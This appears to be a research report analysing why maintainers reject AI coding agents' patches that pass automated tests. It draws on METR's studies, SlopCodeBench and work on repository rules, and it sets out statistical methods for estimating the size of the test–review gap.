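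Solve rates on SlopCodeBench problems fall at later checkpoints. In the earlier version, only 0.5% of runs met the strict standard at the last checkpoint. The strict rate is bound to fall, though, because a run with an uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint also fails every later checkpoint.

The isolated rate doesn't have this problem, and it also fell, from about 26% to 7% (calculated from the published ratios). But the later checkpoints may be harder. Searching by the structure of code is more difficult than searching for exact text, even when a programmer starts with a clean program. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to give some agents a well-written program at a late checkpoint and compare their results with the others'. They never replaced an agent's code, because they wanted its early decisions to have consequences.

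The reported correlations offer little support for decay as the cause. Erosion at one checkpoint was almost uncorrelated with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and weakly correlated with its cost (0.17). Program length was a better predictor of both (−0.21 and 0.50). The rise in erosion and verbosity is well established, but this evidence does not establish that it affects correctness. Differences between problems could still be hiding an effect.

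*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses tests to compare an agent's performance on the same follow-up task when it builds on agent-written code and when it builds on comparable human-written code. The paper concludes that agents' code creates maintenance problems that compound as others reuse or extend it.

### Will human standards matter if machines maintain the code?

Many of the maintainers' refusals concern how easily people can read and change the code. If agents take over reading and changing it, maintainers' preferences might become irrelevant, and the test score might be the better measure.

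Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, more cheaply than people. He says human reviewers mostly catch surface problems and will either hold up the growing volume of agents' code or approve it without proper scrutiny. He would have a second, independent agent review most changes by mostly the same standards, and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must answer legally.

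The paper contains no new experiment. One of its main pieces of evidence is that agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, as measured by automated tests. METR's maintainers refused many patches that had passed these tests, so a high score can't show that reviewers are unnecessary.

Monperrus also answers the objection that only people can keep a large system coherent. He thinks this work belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, not in the review of each change. SlopCodeBench suggests a difficulty with that answer, because Opus 4.7's main function deteriorated through a series of additions, none of which was obviously an architectural decision. A person or a tool has to notice such additions as they arrive.

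An agent might be able to do that, but SlopCodeBench did not include a reviewing agent. The closest it came was instructing models to avoid untidy code. With three OpenAI models, these instructions reduced verbosity by 28 to 36% and erosion by 34 to 58%. Quality still declined over the checkpoints for two of the three, and GPT-5.5's strict solve rate dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%.

The more radical claim, that tidy code hardly matters to machines, has some support from the weak correlations in SlopCodeBench and from a controlled experiment in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026). Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality. He made pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in cleanliness, and ran Claude Code on them 660 times. Its pass rate was the same on both versions, but on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8% less text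 and reopened files 34% less often.

Untidy code may therefore make an agent's work more expensive without making it fail, at least over a few tasks. SlopCodeBench's problems end after three to eight checkpoints, while scikit-learn's maintainers have to plan years ahead. Even if untidiness has little effect on agents, reviewers are just as justified in rejecting code that does the wrong thing.

The evidence on agents' code after merging is encouraging so far. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed pull requests from five agents and from comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Projects reverted Codex's changes half as often as human ones, and Devin's 1.3 times as often. But the projects had chosen which changes to merge, so the results don't show how agents' code would fare without review.

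## Do agents fail review because they cannot meet the standard or because nobody stated it?

Agents seem to fail review partly because nobody stated the standard and partly because they cannot meet it. When researchers give agents a project's written rules, the agents follow more of them but still break many, and their test scores don't clearly improve. No published experiment seems to have measured whether maintainers then accept more of the work.

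The claim that tests overstate what agents can do has three possible meanings:

- An agent's first attempt is often unusable, even if it passes the tests.
- The agent could not produce usable work even with better instructions.
- The agent could not produce usable work even after a reviewer explained what was wrong.

METR's two studies support only the statement about first attempts, because METR did not compare different instructions or pass the reviewers' comments back to the agents in either one. In 2025 METR left open whether the failures were "fundamental or resolvable", and in 2026 it wrote that it was not claiming a limit on what agents can do.

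Missing instructions can't explain every refusal. Maintainers don't need to state that a patch should fix the bug without breaking the rest of the program, so an unstated standard doesn't explain a false accept unless the issue was vague. The question remains open for requirements such as tests, documentation and coding conventions. In 2026 METR excused missing tests, but not breaches of the projects' conventions.

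### What METR told its agent in 2025

METR published the full prompt from its 2025 study. In it, METR told the agent to solve the issue, search the project for context if anything was ambiguous, test the solution, and run linting (automated style checks) if the project had it. The pull request had to include proof that the solution worked, detailed testing instructions and any scripts the agent had used for testing.

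This table compares the prompt with the five criteria METR used to mark the work. The last column adds up METR's marks for the 15 pull requests.

| What METR marked | What the prompt said about it | Pull requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | Solve the issue and test the solution | 12 of 15 |
| Adequate tests | Add any testing scripts to the pull request | 14 of 15 |
| Documentation | Nothing about the project's documentation | 11 of 13 |
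| Formatting, type annotations and style checks | Run the project's linting, if it has any | 11 of 15 |
| Other code quality | Nothing | 9 of 15 |

The agent could follow the instruction about scripts by uploading a demonstration without adding anything to the project's own test suite. METR also told it that the reviewer would not know the project well. A maintainer would know it well, and would probably care more about the usual tests and documentation than about a step-by-step demonstration. So the marks for tests and documentation partly measured whether the agent guessed what the reviewer would look for.

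The marks for formatting suggest that clearer instructions would not have prevented every failure. The prompt covered style checks but not general code quality, yet the agent failed on formatting more often than on general code quality. METR does not report whether the agent skipped the checks or ignored their results.

In one case, the agent had specific instructions about tests, but METR's reviewer still found its tests inadequate. METR had given the agent a comment from the hypothesis issue about type aliases, which named the file where the new tests should go and a configuration change they needed.

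### Should an agent need to be told?

One could argue that the agent got the same guidance as a human contributor, who doesn't receive a list of grading criteria either. A competent newcomer reads the contribution guide and follows the example of similar code. The two stdlib issues that METR reproduces both link to a related package in the library, which the agent could have used as a model. On this view, failing to look for the standard is itself a weakness, because a contributor who has to be told everything creates work for the maintainers.

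Evidence suggests that agents often don't look for the stated standard. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. The model Qwen 3.5 Flash had to add a case-sensitivity option to a filter that groups items. It wrote tests and updated the description in the code, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But it did not add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires. The guide was in the repository the agent was working on.

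Even telling agents where to find the rules may not be enough. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the web address of each project's contributor documentation and told them to consult it before starting. The agents tried to fetch it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its text in 12.6%, partly because of technical problems such as limits on tool output length. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the documentation in 50% of runs with one scaffold and 76% with the other, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4% with either.

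The comparison with human contributors is still not quite fair, because they get to revise their work, and the people who wrote METR's 2025 tasks already knew the projects well. Some rules are also impossible to guess from general experience. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while the web framework Flask prohibits one.

The reason for asking also matters. If one extra sentence in the prompt would make an agent write a changelog entry, a developer can easily get that behaviour, even though the agent should perhaps have found the rule by itself.

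### Giving agents the rules

Dang and colleagues also tested what happens when agents don't have to search for the rules. They extracted 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and wrote a small program to check compliance with each one. Four models then attempted all 500 tasks in two scaffolds, once with only the address of the documentation and once with the rules in a local file. The models had to prepare a complete pull request, not just a patch.

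With the rules in a file, the agents followed 64.4% of the applicable rules in one scaffold, up from 55.7%, and 67.0% in the other, up from 58.2%. The share of tasks that passed the SWE-bench tests fell by less than one percentage point in both. The effect depended on the kind of rule, as these averages for the OpenHands scaffold show:

| Kind of rule | Followed with the address only | Followed with the rules in a file |
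|---|---|---|
| Version control and commit messages | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request descriptions and changelogs | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality, including automated checks | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Use of AI, including its disclosure | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

Compliance improved most for rules that are arbitrary but easy to follow. For example, the first line of a Django commit message should be in the past tense and end with a full stop. Compliance with documentation rules hardly changed, but few of those rules applied to these tasks because bug fixes seldom need new documentation.

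These figures don't show how many more patches a maintainer would accept. About half of the violations in runs that passed the tests concerned how the agent worked, such as whether it ran the test suite before saving its changes. A maintainer who reads only the finished patch might not notice them. Many of the checking programs only approximate their rules. The experiment also had no condition in which agents were told nothing about the rules, so it may understate the effect of stating them.

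He and colleagues compared agents that had files describing a repository's rules and habits ("norms") with agents that got only the task and the repository. They used 121 tasks from six Python projects, each asking for a new feature. Another language model had searched each repository for its norms and written the files before the agents started.

| Model | Contribution norms followed | Tasks that passed the tests | Tasks that passed the tests and met every norm |
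|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% → 49% | 60% → 69% | 4 → 10 of 121 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% → 43% | 45% → 52% | 3 → 6 of 121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% → 33% | 31% → 36% | 1 → 2 of 121 |

Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, code comments, style and type annotations, so they resemble most of the faults METR found in its agent's work. All three models improved on these norms by a statistically significant amount, but the changes in the other two columns could be due to chance.

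He and colleagues also gave agents automatically generated documentation explaining how the code works. This made little difference to how well the agents followed the contribution norms, which suggests that the agents needed explicit rules and not just more information about the project.

The last column stays low partly because it requires an agent to meet every applicable norm, and tasks had about eight on average. An agent that met each of eight norms 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). A maintainer might forgive some of these lapses, but the automatic documentation check tested only whether the right document had changed, so it also passed misleading text. The three models are also lightweight, and stronger models might do better.

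Agents can also break a requirement that is stated in the task. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 artificial repair tasks, each with a separate requirement based on a real reviewer's comment. In one task, the program should report an error when it meets an unsupported data type, and the requirement is that the error message names the type. Across four models, 644 repairs passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the stated requirement. An unstated standard can't explain those failures. Cognition's FrontierCode, whose prompts include project guidelines, also remains difficult for leading models.

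General requests for tidy code can also have a cost, since they lowered GPT-5.5's solve rate on SlopCodeBench.

### Why instruction files barely change test scores

Many projects now keep their instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's scaffold loads automatically. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. It ran four combinations of model and scaffold with the developers' own file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file.

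The developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of a run by 23%. The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect, in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. Khatri examined the attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Khatri judged this a poor design choice that missing information about the project would not explain. With so few tasks,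 though, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

Both studies graded the work only with tests, so they could not detect whether the files improved changelogs or names. The results suggest that missing project knowledge is not the main reason agents write code that doesn't work, but they don't show whether it is the main reason maintainers reject working code.

### A second attempt after review

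METR's 2025 agent reviewed its own work to some extent. METR told it to download its finished patch, compare the changes with what it had intended, and keep revising until it was satisfied. But this comparison will not reveal missing documentation if the agent never intended to write any.

Comments from someone else could point out such omissions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) comes close to testing this. An automated review tool comments on a patch, a coding agent revises the patch in response, and tests check whether the revision fixed problems that human reviewers originally raised. The purpose is to compare review tools, so if a revision fails, the comment may have been unhelpful or the agent may have been unable to act on it. The outcome is again a test result, not a reviewer's decision.

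A conversation with the reviewer could help even when the code is already good, because in an ordinary review the maintainer can ask about the reasons for a design. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, found that those rejected for poor design often included no reasons for their design choices. It warns that reviewers may reject sound solutions because they cannot see the reasoning.

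No published study seems to report how many of an agent's patches maintainers accept before and after they comment on them. METR already has much of the material for one, because its maintainers explained their refusals in writing. Researchers could take the patches that passed the tests but that maintainers refused, and divide them at random into four groups:

1. The patch stays as it is.
2. The agent tries again, with no new information.
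3. The agent tries again with the project's written standards.
4. The agent tries again with the maintainer's comments.

Other maintainers of the same project would then review all the patches without knowing which group each came from, and the researchers would rerun the tests to check whether the revisions had broken anything. The unchanged patches are needed because maintainers' verdicts vary, as the refusals of golden patches in METR's 2026 study showed, so maintainers would probably accept some refused patches on a second look. The group that tries again without new information would show how much a second attempt helps by itself.

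If the written standards raised acceptance well above that level, unstated requirements caused many of the original refusals. If only the maintainers' comments raised it, the agents could meet the standard but needed someone to point out where they had fallen short. If neither helped, that would be good evidence of a limit on what these agents can do. The researchers would also have to record how long the maintainers spent on their comments, because a maintainer who dictates the code line by line has done the agent's work.

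## What can a study of 18 tasks or four reviewers establish?

In METR's two studies, reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed the tests. The studies are too small to show how much passing code reviewers would reject on other tasks and projects. The 2025 study leaves the gap between the test pass rate and the reviewers' acceptance rate very uncertain, even for the kind of task it covered. The 2026 study measured that gap fairly well in three projects, but the projects differ so much that their average is a poor guide to the gap in other projects.

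METR published most of the figures needed to answer this question. Unless a source is named, the intervals and statistical tests below are this report's own calculations from those figures.

### What zero out of 15 means

In 2025 the reviewers accepted none of the 15 pull requests they examined. The agent's true rate, meaning the share it would get right over a very large number of similar tasks, could still be above zero. The usual formula for the margin of error of a proportion p in a sample of n is:

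margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

When p is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, however small the sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as one reason to avoid the formula for small evaluations. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed results, has the same defect here, because any sample drawn from 15 refusals consists of 15 refusals. Either method would produce an interval from 0 to 0, like the one METR removed from the main chart of its *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*.

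The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. If the agent's true rate is r, the chance of 15 refusals in a row is (1 − r)¹⁵. At r = 10% this chance is 21%, so a true rate of 10% is easily compatible with the data. At r = 22% it falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 15 | 95% interval for 0 of 4 |
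|---|---|---|
| Usual formula or bootstrap | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0% |
| Wilson | 0 to 20% | 0 to 49% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2 to 21% | 0.5 to 52% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 22% | 0 to 60% |

The last column covers the four pull requests that had passed all the tests. With so few, the true acceptance rate for passing work could be above one half.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. Even with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers don't really conflict over a sample of 15.

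The 22% limit also depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. If METR's staff accepted only 68% of truly mergeable work, the same share of golden patches that the maintainers accepted in 2026, the limit would rise to 22 ÷ 0.68 = 32%.

More runs on the same 18 tasks would not have helped much. Miller attributes the uncertainty in a score to two sources, the choice of questions and variation in the model's answers to each one. Repeated runs reduce only the second. In his example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, even an unlimited number of runs removes only two-thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

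### Why the direction was nearly certain

Each of the 15 pull requests got two grades, so the grades should be compared within each pull request. McNemar's test does this using only the pull requests on which the two grades disagree. There were four, and in all four the automated tests passed a pull request that the reviewer rejected.

If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, well above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Five in the same direction would have given 0.0625, so the study needed at least six for a significant result. Even if METR's reviewers were certain to reject everything, six disagreements would require at least six passes in 15 attempts, and an agent that passes the tests 38% of the time achieves that only slightly more than half the time.

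That matters less than it seems, because there was no reason to expect disagreements to split evenly. METR's standard for merging required working code and four other things, so it was nearly always going to be stricter than the tests, which check only whether the code works. The opposite disagreement could occur only if the tests failed code that the reviewer thought worked and the reviewer found nothing else wrong with it.

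The size of the gap between the tests and the review is informative, but it is very uncertain. Four of the 15 attempts (27%) passed the tests and failed the review, and the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 8% to 55%. Test scores would slightly overstate how much of the work a project could use if the true share were near 8%, and would be almost useless for estimating it if the share were near 55%.

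In the 2026 study, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as refused, so the uncorrected gap could not have been negative. The corrected gap would have been negative if maintainers had accepted passing AI patches more often than golden patches. They accepted about 40% of the AI patches and 68% of the golden ones, so the direction of the corrected gap is a real finding.

### How precise is the 24-point gap?

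METR reports a corrected gap of 24.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error comes from a bootstrap that resamples individual patches and treats the 68% baseline as exact, both of which make the result look more precise than it is.

The baseline comes from 47 golden patches, of which 32 were accepted. The Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 54% to 80%. The corrected gap would be 15 points (58 − 23 ÷ 0.54) if the true baseline were 54%, and 29 points if it were 80%.

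The patches are also not independent, because five models attempted the same 95 issues, and all five will probably do well on an issue with an obvious solution. For such groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for how much results within a group vary together. He found that clustering could triple the standard error on reading-comprehension benchmarks with many questions about each passage.

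METR's published figures don't show how similar the five models' results were, but they are enough to calculate a worst case. If all five models had the same outcome on every issue, the study would contain only as much information as 95 patches, and the standard error from sampling would be √5 times as large.

| Sources of uncertainty included | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
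| Choice of patches (METR's figure) | 2.7 points | 19 to 29 points |
| Also the golden baseline | 4.3 points | 16 to 33 points |
| Also the worst case for shared issues | 6.9 points | 11 to 38 points |

So the gap within these three projects is not a statistical accident. Its size is less certain than METR's error bars suggest.

Comparisons between models are weaker because each model has only a fifth of the data. GPT-5's corrected gap was about 39 points, 18 more than the 20.6-point average for the four Claude models. METR's figures imply a standard error of about 6 points for a single model's gap and about 6.7 for this difference. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But any of the five models could have stood out, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 4%.

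With about 60 passing patches per model and acceptance rates near 40%, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 25 points between two models' acceptance rates, and would usually miss much smaller differences. Miller recommends doing this calculation before an evaluation and, when models answer the same questions, comparing their results on each question. This accounts for differences in question difficulty and can make the comparison noticeably more precise without requiring more data.

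### What maintainers' mistakes do to the correction

METR illustrates its correction with a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time. METR divides this by the 68% baseline to get 50%. Treating 50% as the share of patches that are truly mergeable assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones.

A more general formula allows for both mistakes. Let q be the true share of mergeable patches, s the chance that a maintainer accepts a mergeable patch, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts one that isn't mergeable. The acceptance rate a is then made up of correct and mistaken acceptances:

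a = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives:

q = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

With a = 0.34 and s = 0.68, setting f = 0 gives q = 0.50, which is METR's result. If maintainers wrongly accept one bad patch in ten (f = 0.10), q falls to 0.24 ÷ 0.58 = 0.41.

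In the study, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, so they could wrongly accept only those. The formula therefore applies to their 40% acceptance rate among passing patches, and the result must then be multiplied by 58%, the share of attempts that passed.

| Bad patches that maintainers wrongly accept | Mergeable share in METR's 34% example | Corrected gap in the 2026 study |
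|---|---|---|
| 0% (METR's assumption) | 50% | 24 points |
| 5% | 46% | 26 points |
| 10% | 41% | 28 points |
| 20% | 29% | 34 points |

Correcting for mistaken acceptances would widen the estimated gap, so METR's assumption keeps its estimate low. If maintainers wrongly accepted about 21% of bad patches, those mistakes would cancel out their mistaken rejections, and the uncorrected gap of 35 points would be right.

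METR has no good estimate of f, because it did not plant patches that everyone agreed were bad. Its closest evidence is a small check of patches that failed the tests. METR treated the approval in that check as a test error, but the maintainer may have missed a bug, and we can't tell which from the approval alone.

### What does the 68% measure?

The formula takes s to be 68%, and this is also open to question. Maintainers refused 15 golden patches that their projects had once merged. There are several possible reasons, and they lead to different corrections:

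- Maintainers' verdicts may vary from day to day and from person to person. A mergeable patch then has a 68% chance of acceptance, METR's correction is right, and the gap is about 24 points.
- The projects may have raised their standards since they merged these patches, some of them years ago. The 15 refusals would then be correct by today's standards. They would reveal nothing about how often maintainers refuse good work, and if maintainers otherwise made no mistakes, the gap would be the uncorrected 35 points.
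- Maintainers may have recognised some golden patches and accepted them for that reason. An unfamiliar patch of the same quality would do worse. If its chance were 55%, for example, the gap would be 16 points.
- AI patches that deserve to be merged may only just deserve it, whereas golden patches had already been through review. Borderline work is more likely to be refused by mistake, so the 68% would be too high for the AI patches and the gap again smaller than 24 points.

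Repeated reviews could distinguish between the first two explanations. A second maintainer would accept many of the 15 refused golden patches if verdicts vary at random, but would refuse most of them again if standards have risen. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them, so it has no pairs of verdicts to compare.

The maintainers' progress ratings partly avoid the problem. They rated about 85% of the golden patches at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so the result depends less on why the others fell short. The uncorrected gap on this more lenient standard was 23.8 points. The correction, which now divides by 0.85 instead of 0.68, reduces it to about 18 points, which is smaller than 24 but still substantial.

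### Three projects as a sample of three

All the intervals so far apply only to more patches of the same kind, from the same projects, reviewed by the same people. Most readers want to know about software development in general, or at least about the rest of SWE-bench. For that purpose, the number of projects matters much more than the number of patches from each, and METR sampled only three projects.

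| Project | Issues | Maintainers | Corrected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

Each gap is at least four times its standard error, if one accepts METR's method for calculating standard errors. The gap also varies between projects by more than chance would explain, since it is 25 points larger for pytest than for scikit-learn, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points.

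This difference has no clear explanation. The pytest project may have conventions that agents find hard to follow, or its only reviewer may be unusually strict about AI-written code. Another reviewer would have to review the same patches to find out which.

To estimate the average gap across other projects, one can treat the three gaps as three observations. Their mean is 28.2 points and their standard deviation is 13.1, so the standard error is 13.1 ÷ √3 = 7.6. With only three observations, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −4 to 61 points.

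Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the same difficulty with test scores on SWE-bench Verified. For a typical agent, only 3.4% of the variance in results lies between projects. This sounds negligible, but even small similarities add up when many tasks come from one project. With m tasks per project and a share ρ of the variance between projects, concentrating the tasks multiplies the variance of the score by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

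design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 32 tasks from each of three projects, the factor is 1 + 31 × 0.034 = 2.05, which makes the standard error 1.4 times as large. For METR's gap, the standard errors in the table imply that roughly 4% of the variance lies between projects. But each project supplied about 158 attempts by the five models, so the factor is about 7.7. The standard error therefore nearly triples, from 2.7 to about 7.5 points, close to the 7.6 calculated from the three gaps.

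Statistical software cannot make up for the shortage of projects. A common technique is to bootstrap whole projects instead of single tasks. In Qiu's experiments with 40 tasks, the 95% intervals this produced contained the true score 82% of the time when the tasks came from four projects, 53% of the time when they came from two, and never when they came from one. His solution is to estimate the variation between projects from earlier results on the same benchmark. That works for test scores, which many developers have published, but there seems to be no comparable collection of maintainers' verdicts on the other nine projects.

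The interval of 28 ± 33 is too wide in some respects. METR covered a quarter of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, so if the question is only about those projects, the standard correction for this coverage narrows the interval to 28 ± 28. Maintainers of any project are also unlikely to prefer agents' first drafts to reviewed human code, so the negative part of the interval deserves little weight.

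In another respect it is too optimistic, because it assumes that METR chose the three projects at random. METR wrote to maintainers and worked with those who agreed, who may be more interested in AI than their colleagues or more critical of it. An average over projects also gives Django the same weight as any other project, although Django supplies almost half of the benchmark's tasks.

If other projects vary as much as these three, a study would need about nine projects to estimate the average gap to within 10 points. METR had 265 passing patches reviewed. Reviewing the same number from nine projects, about 30 from each, would give a much better estimate of the gap in a tenth project, though recruiting maintainers is probably harder than paying for additional reviews.

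The 2025 study provides even weaker evidence about other software. It covered two projects, and 15 of its 18 tasks came from one of them, stdlib. Applying its result more widely requires a judgement about how typical stdlib is.

### How a few reviews can correct many test scores

Reviews are expensive and test results are cheap, so it makes sense to combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. A researcher has a cheap, possibly biased measurement for many cases and the trusted measurement for a few. The few cases reveal the average error of the cheap measurement, and the researcher subtracts it:

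estimated acceptance rate = pass rate of all the unreviewed attempts − average gap among the reviewed attempts

Its margin of error combines the uncertainty of the two parts:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the individual gaps ÷ number reviewed + variance of the test results ÷ number unreviewed)

An attempt's individual gap is 1 if it passed the tests but the reviewer rejected it, −1 if it failed the tests but the reviewer accepted it, and 0 if the two grades agree.

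Suppose reviewers examine 100 attempts, with the same results as in the invented example used earlier to explain the gap. Tests pass 55 attempts, reviewers accept 35, and the two disagree on 30. The agent makes another 1,000 attempts that only the tests grade, and 60% pass. The gap among the reviewed attempts is 20 points, so the estimated reviewer acceptance rate is 60 − 20 = 40%.

The variance of the individual gaps is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the variance of the test results is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.26 ÷ 100 + 0.24 ÷ 1,000), or 10.4 points. The reviews alone give 35% ± 9.3 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise because the tests disagree with reviewers too often, on 30% of attempts.

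A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the test results less weight when they predict reviewers' verdicts poorly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, which is 0.39 in this example. It also compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which here would treat the tests as an imperfect measure of what reviewers would accept.

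The next table shows all four methods. The last column describes a different kind of task, on which tests and reviewers disagree about only 6 of the 100 reviewed attempts. Reviewers refused 5 that passed the tests and found 1 that failed acceptable. The pass rates are the same.

| Method | Disagreement on 30 of 100 | Disagreement on 6 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 35% ± 9.3 | 51% ± 9.8 |
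| Prediction-powered inference | 40% ± 10.4 | 56% ± 5.6 |
| PPI++ | 37% ± 8.4 | 55% ± 5.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 46% ± 19.5 | 57% ± 6.3 |

The estimates differ because the unreviewed attempts passed the tests 5 points more often than the reviewed ones. The estimate from reviews alone does not adjust for this gap, while plain prediction-powered inference adds all 5 points and PPI++ adds 2. The Rogan–Gladen estimator adds 11 because it assumes that a weak instrument detects only part of any real difference, so it scales up the observed one. This also magnifies random differences, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when the instrument is poor. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

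The 1,000 test results are worth about as much as 23 additional reviews when tests and reviewers disagree 30% of the time, and more than 200 when they disagree 6% of the time. Test scores therefore help most when they already agree with reviewers, which is also when a correction matters least.

METR used the tests more efficiently in 2026 by sending maintainers only the patches that passed. At METR's average rates, reviewing 100 randomly chosen attempts would give an acceptance rate of 23% ± 8.2 percentage points. Reviewing 100 passing attempts instead, and estimating the pass rate from 1,000 further test results, would reduce the margin to 5.7 points. This method assumes that maintainers would reject every failing patch.

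These methods require the reviewed attempts to be a random sample of the kind of attempt being studied. Correcting GPT-5's test score with the gap measured on the four Claude models, for example, would have given an estimate about 18 points too high. A new model, project or scaffold therefore needs some reviews of its own.

### Which claims the evidence can bear

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
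| In scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, maintainers accept passing AI patches less often than golden patches | Supported | The gap is clear in each project and survives the worst case for shared issues |
| On tasks like those of 2025, METR's reviewers would accept less than a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work in the same scaffold | Supported | The exact interval for 0 of 15 ends at 22% |
| The corrected gap in the three projects is about 24 points | Suggested | Sampling allows 16 to 33 points, and the size depends on what the 68% measures |
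| GPT-5's patches have a wider gap than those of the Claude models | Suggested | The difference is 2.7 standard errors, but GPT-5 stood out among five models |
| Maintainers of other projects would also refuse much of the code that passes | Suggested | All three projects agree on the direction, but they are not a random sample |
| The average gap across open-source projects has a particular size | Not testable at this size | Three projects give 28 ± 33 points |
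| pytest's wide gap is due to the project and not to its reviewer | Not testable at this size | One person reviewed all of its patches |
| Maintainers refused golden patches because their verdicts vary | Not testable at this size | No second maintainer reviewed the same patches |
| Larger tasks make the gap wider | Not testable at this size | The two studies also differ in projects, reviewers and standards |

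## What does the gap mean for measures of AI progress and productivity?

Anyone who reads a test score as the share of an agent's work that a project could merge will overestimate how useful agents are. It is much less clear whether tests also exaggerate how fast agents are improving. The gap could help explain why AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software, but so could several other bottlenecks.

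### The level and the trend

If tests always overstated agents' usable work by the same factor, a forecast based on test scores would get the growth rate right and would only predict progress too early. But if the share of agents' work that maintainers accept rises more slowly than test scores, the forecast becomes less accurate every year.

METR estimated the trend in its 2026 study by fitting straight lines to the five models' results, ordered by release date. The table shows how much more slowly acceptance rose than test scores. A negative number means acceptance rose faster. The intervals are calculated from METR's standard errors.

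| Data | Difference in points a year | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected for strictness | 9.6 | 5.5 | −1 to 20 |
| All five models, uncorrected | 15.5 | 4.6 | 6 to 25 |
| Only models that led at their release, corrected | 4.1 | 12.1 | −20 to 28 |
| scikit-learn only, corrected | −12.1 | 10.0 | −32 to 8 |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 21.4 | 7.6 | 7 to 36 |
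| pytest only, corrected | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3 to 44 |

The other rows show why METR treats the 9.6-point difference as weak evidence. Leaving out GPT-5, which came out near the end of the period and had an unusually low acceptance rate, more than halves the difference (third row). The standard errors also treat the choice of models as fixed, so they don't cover the chance that five other models would have shown a different trend.

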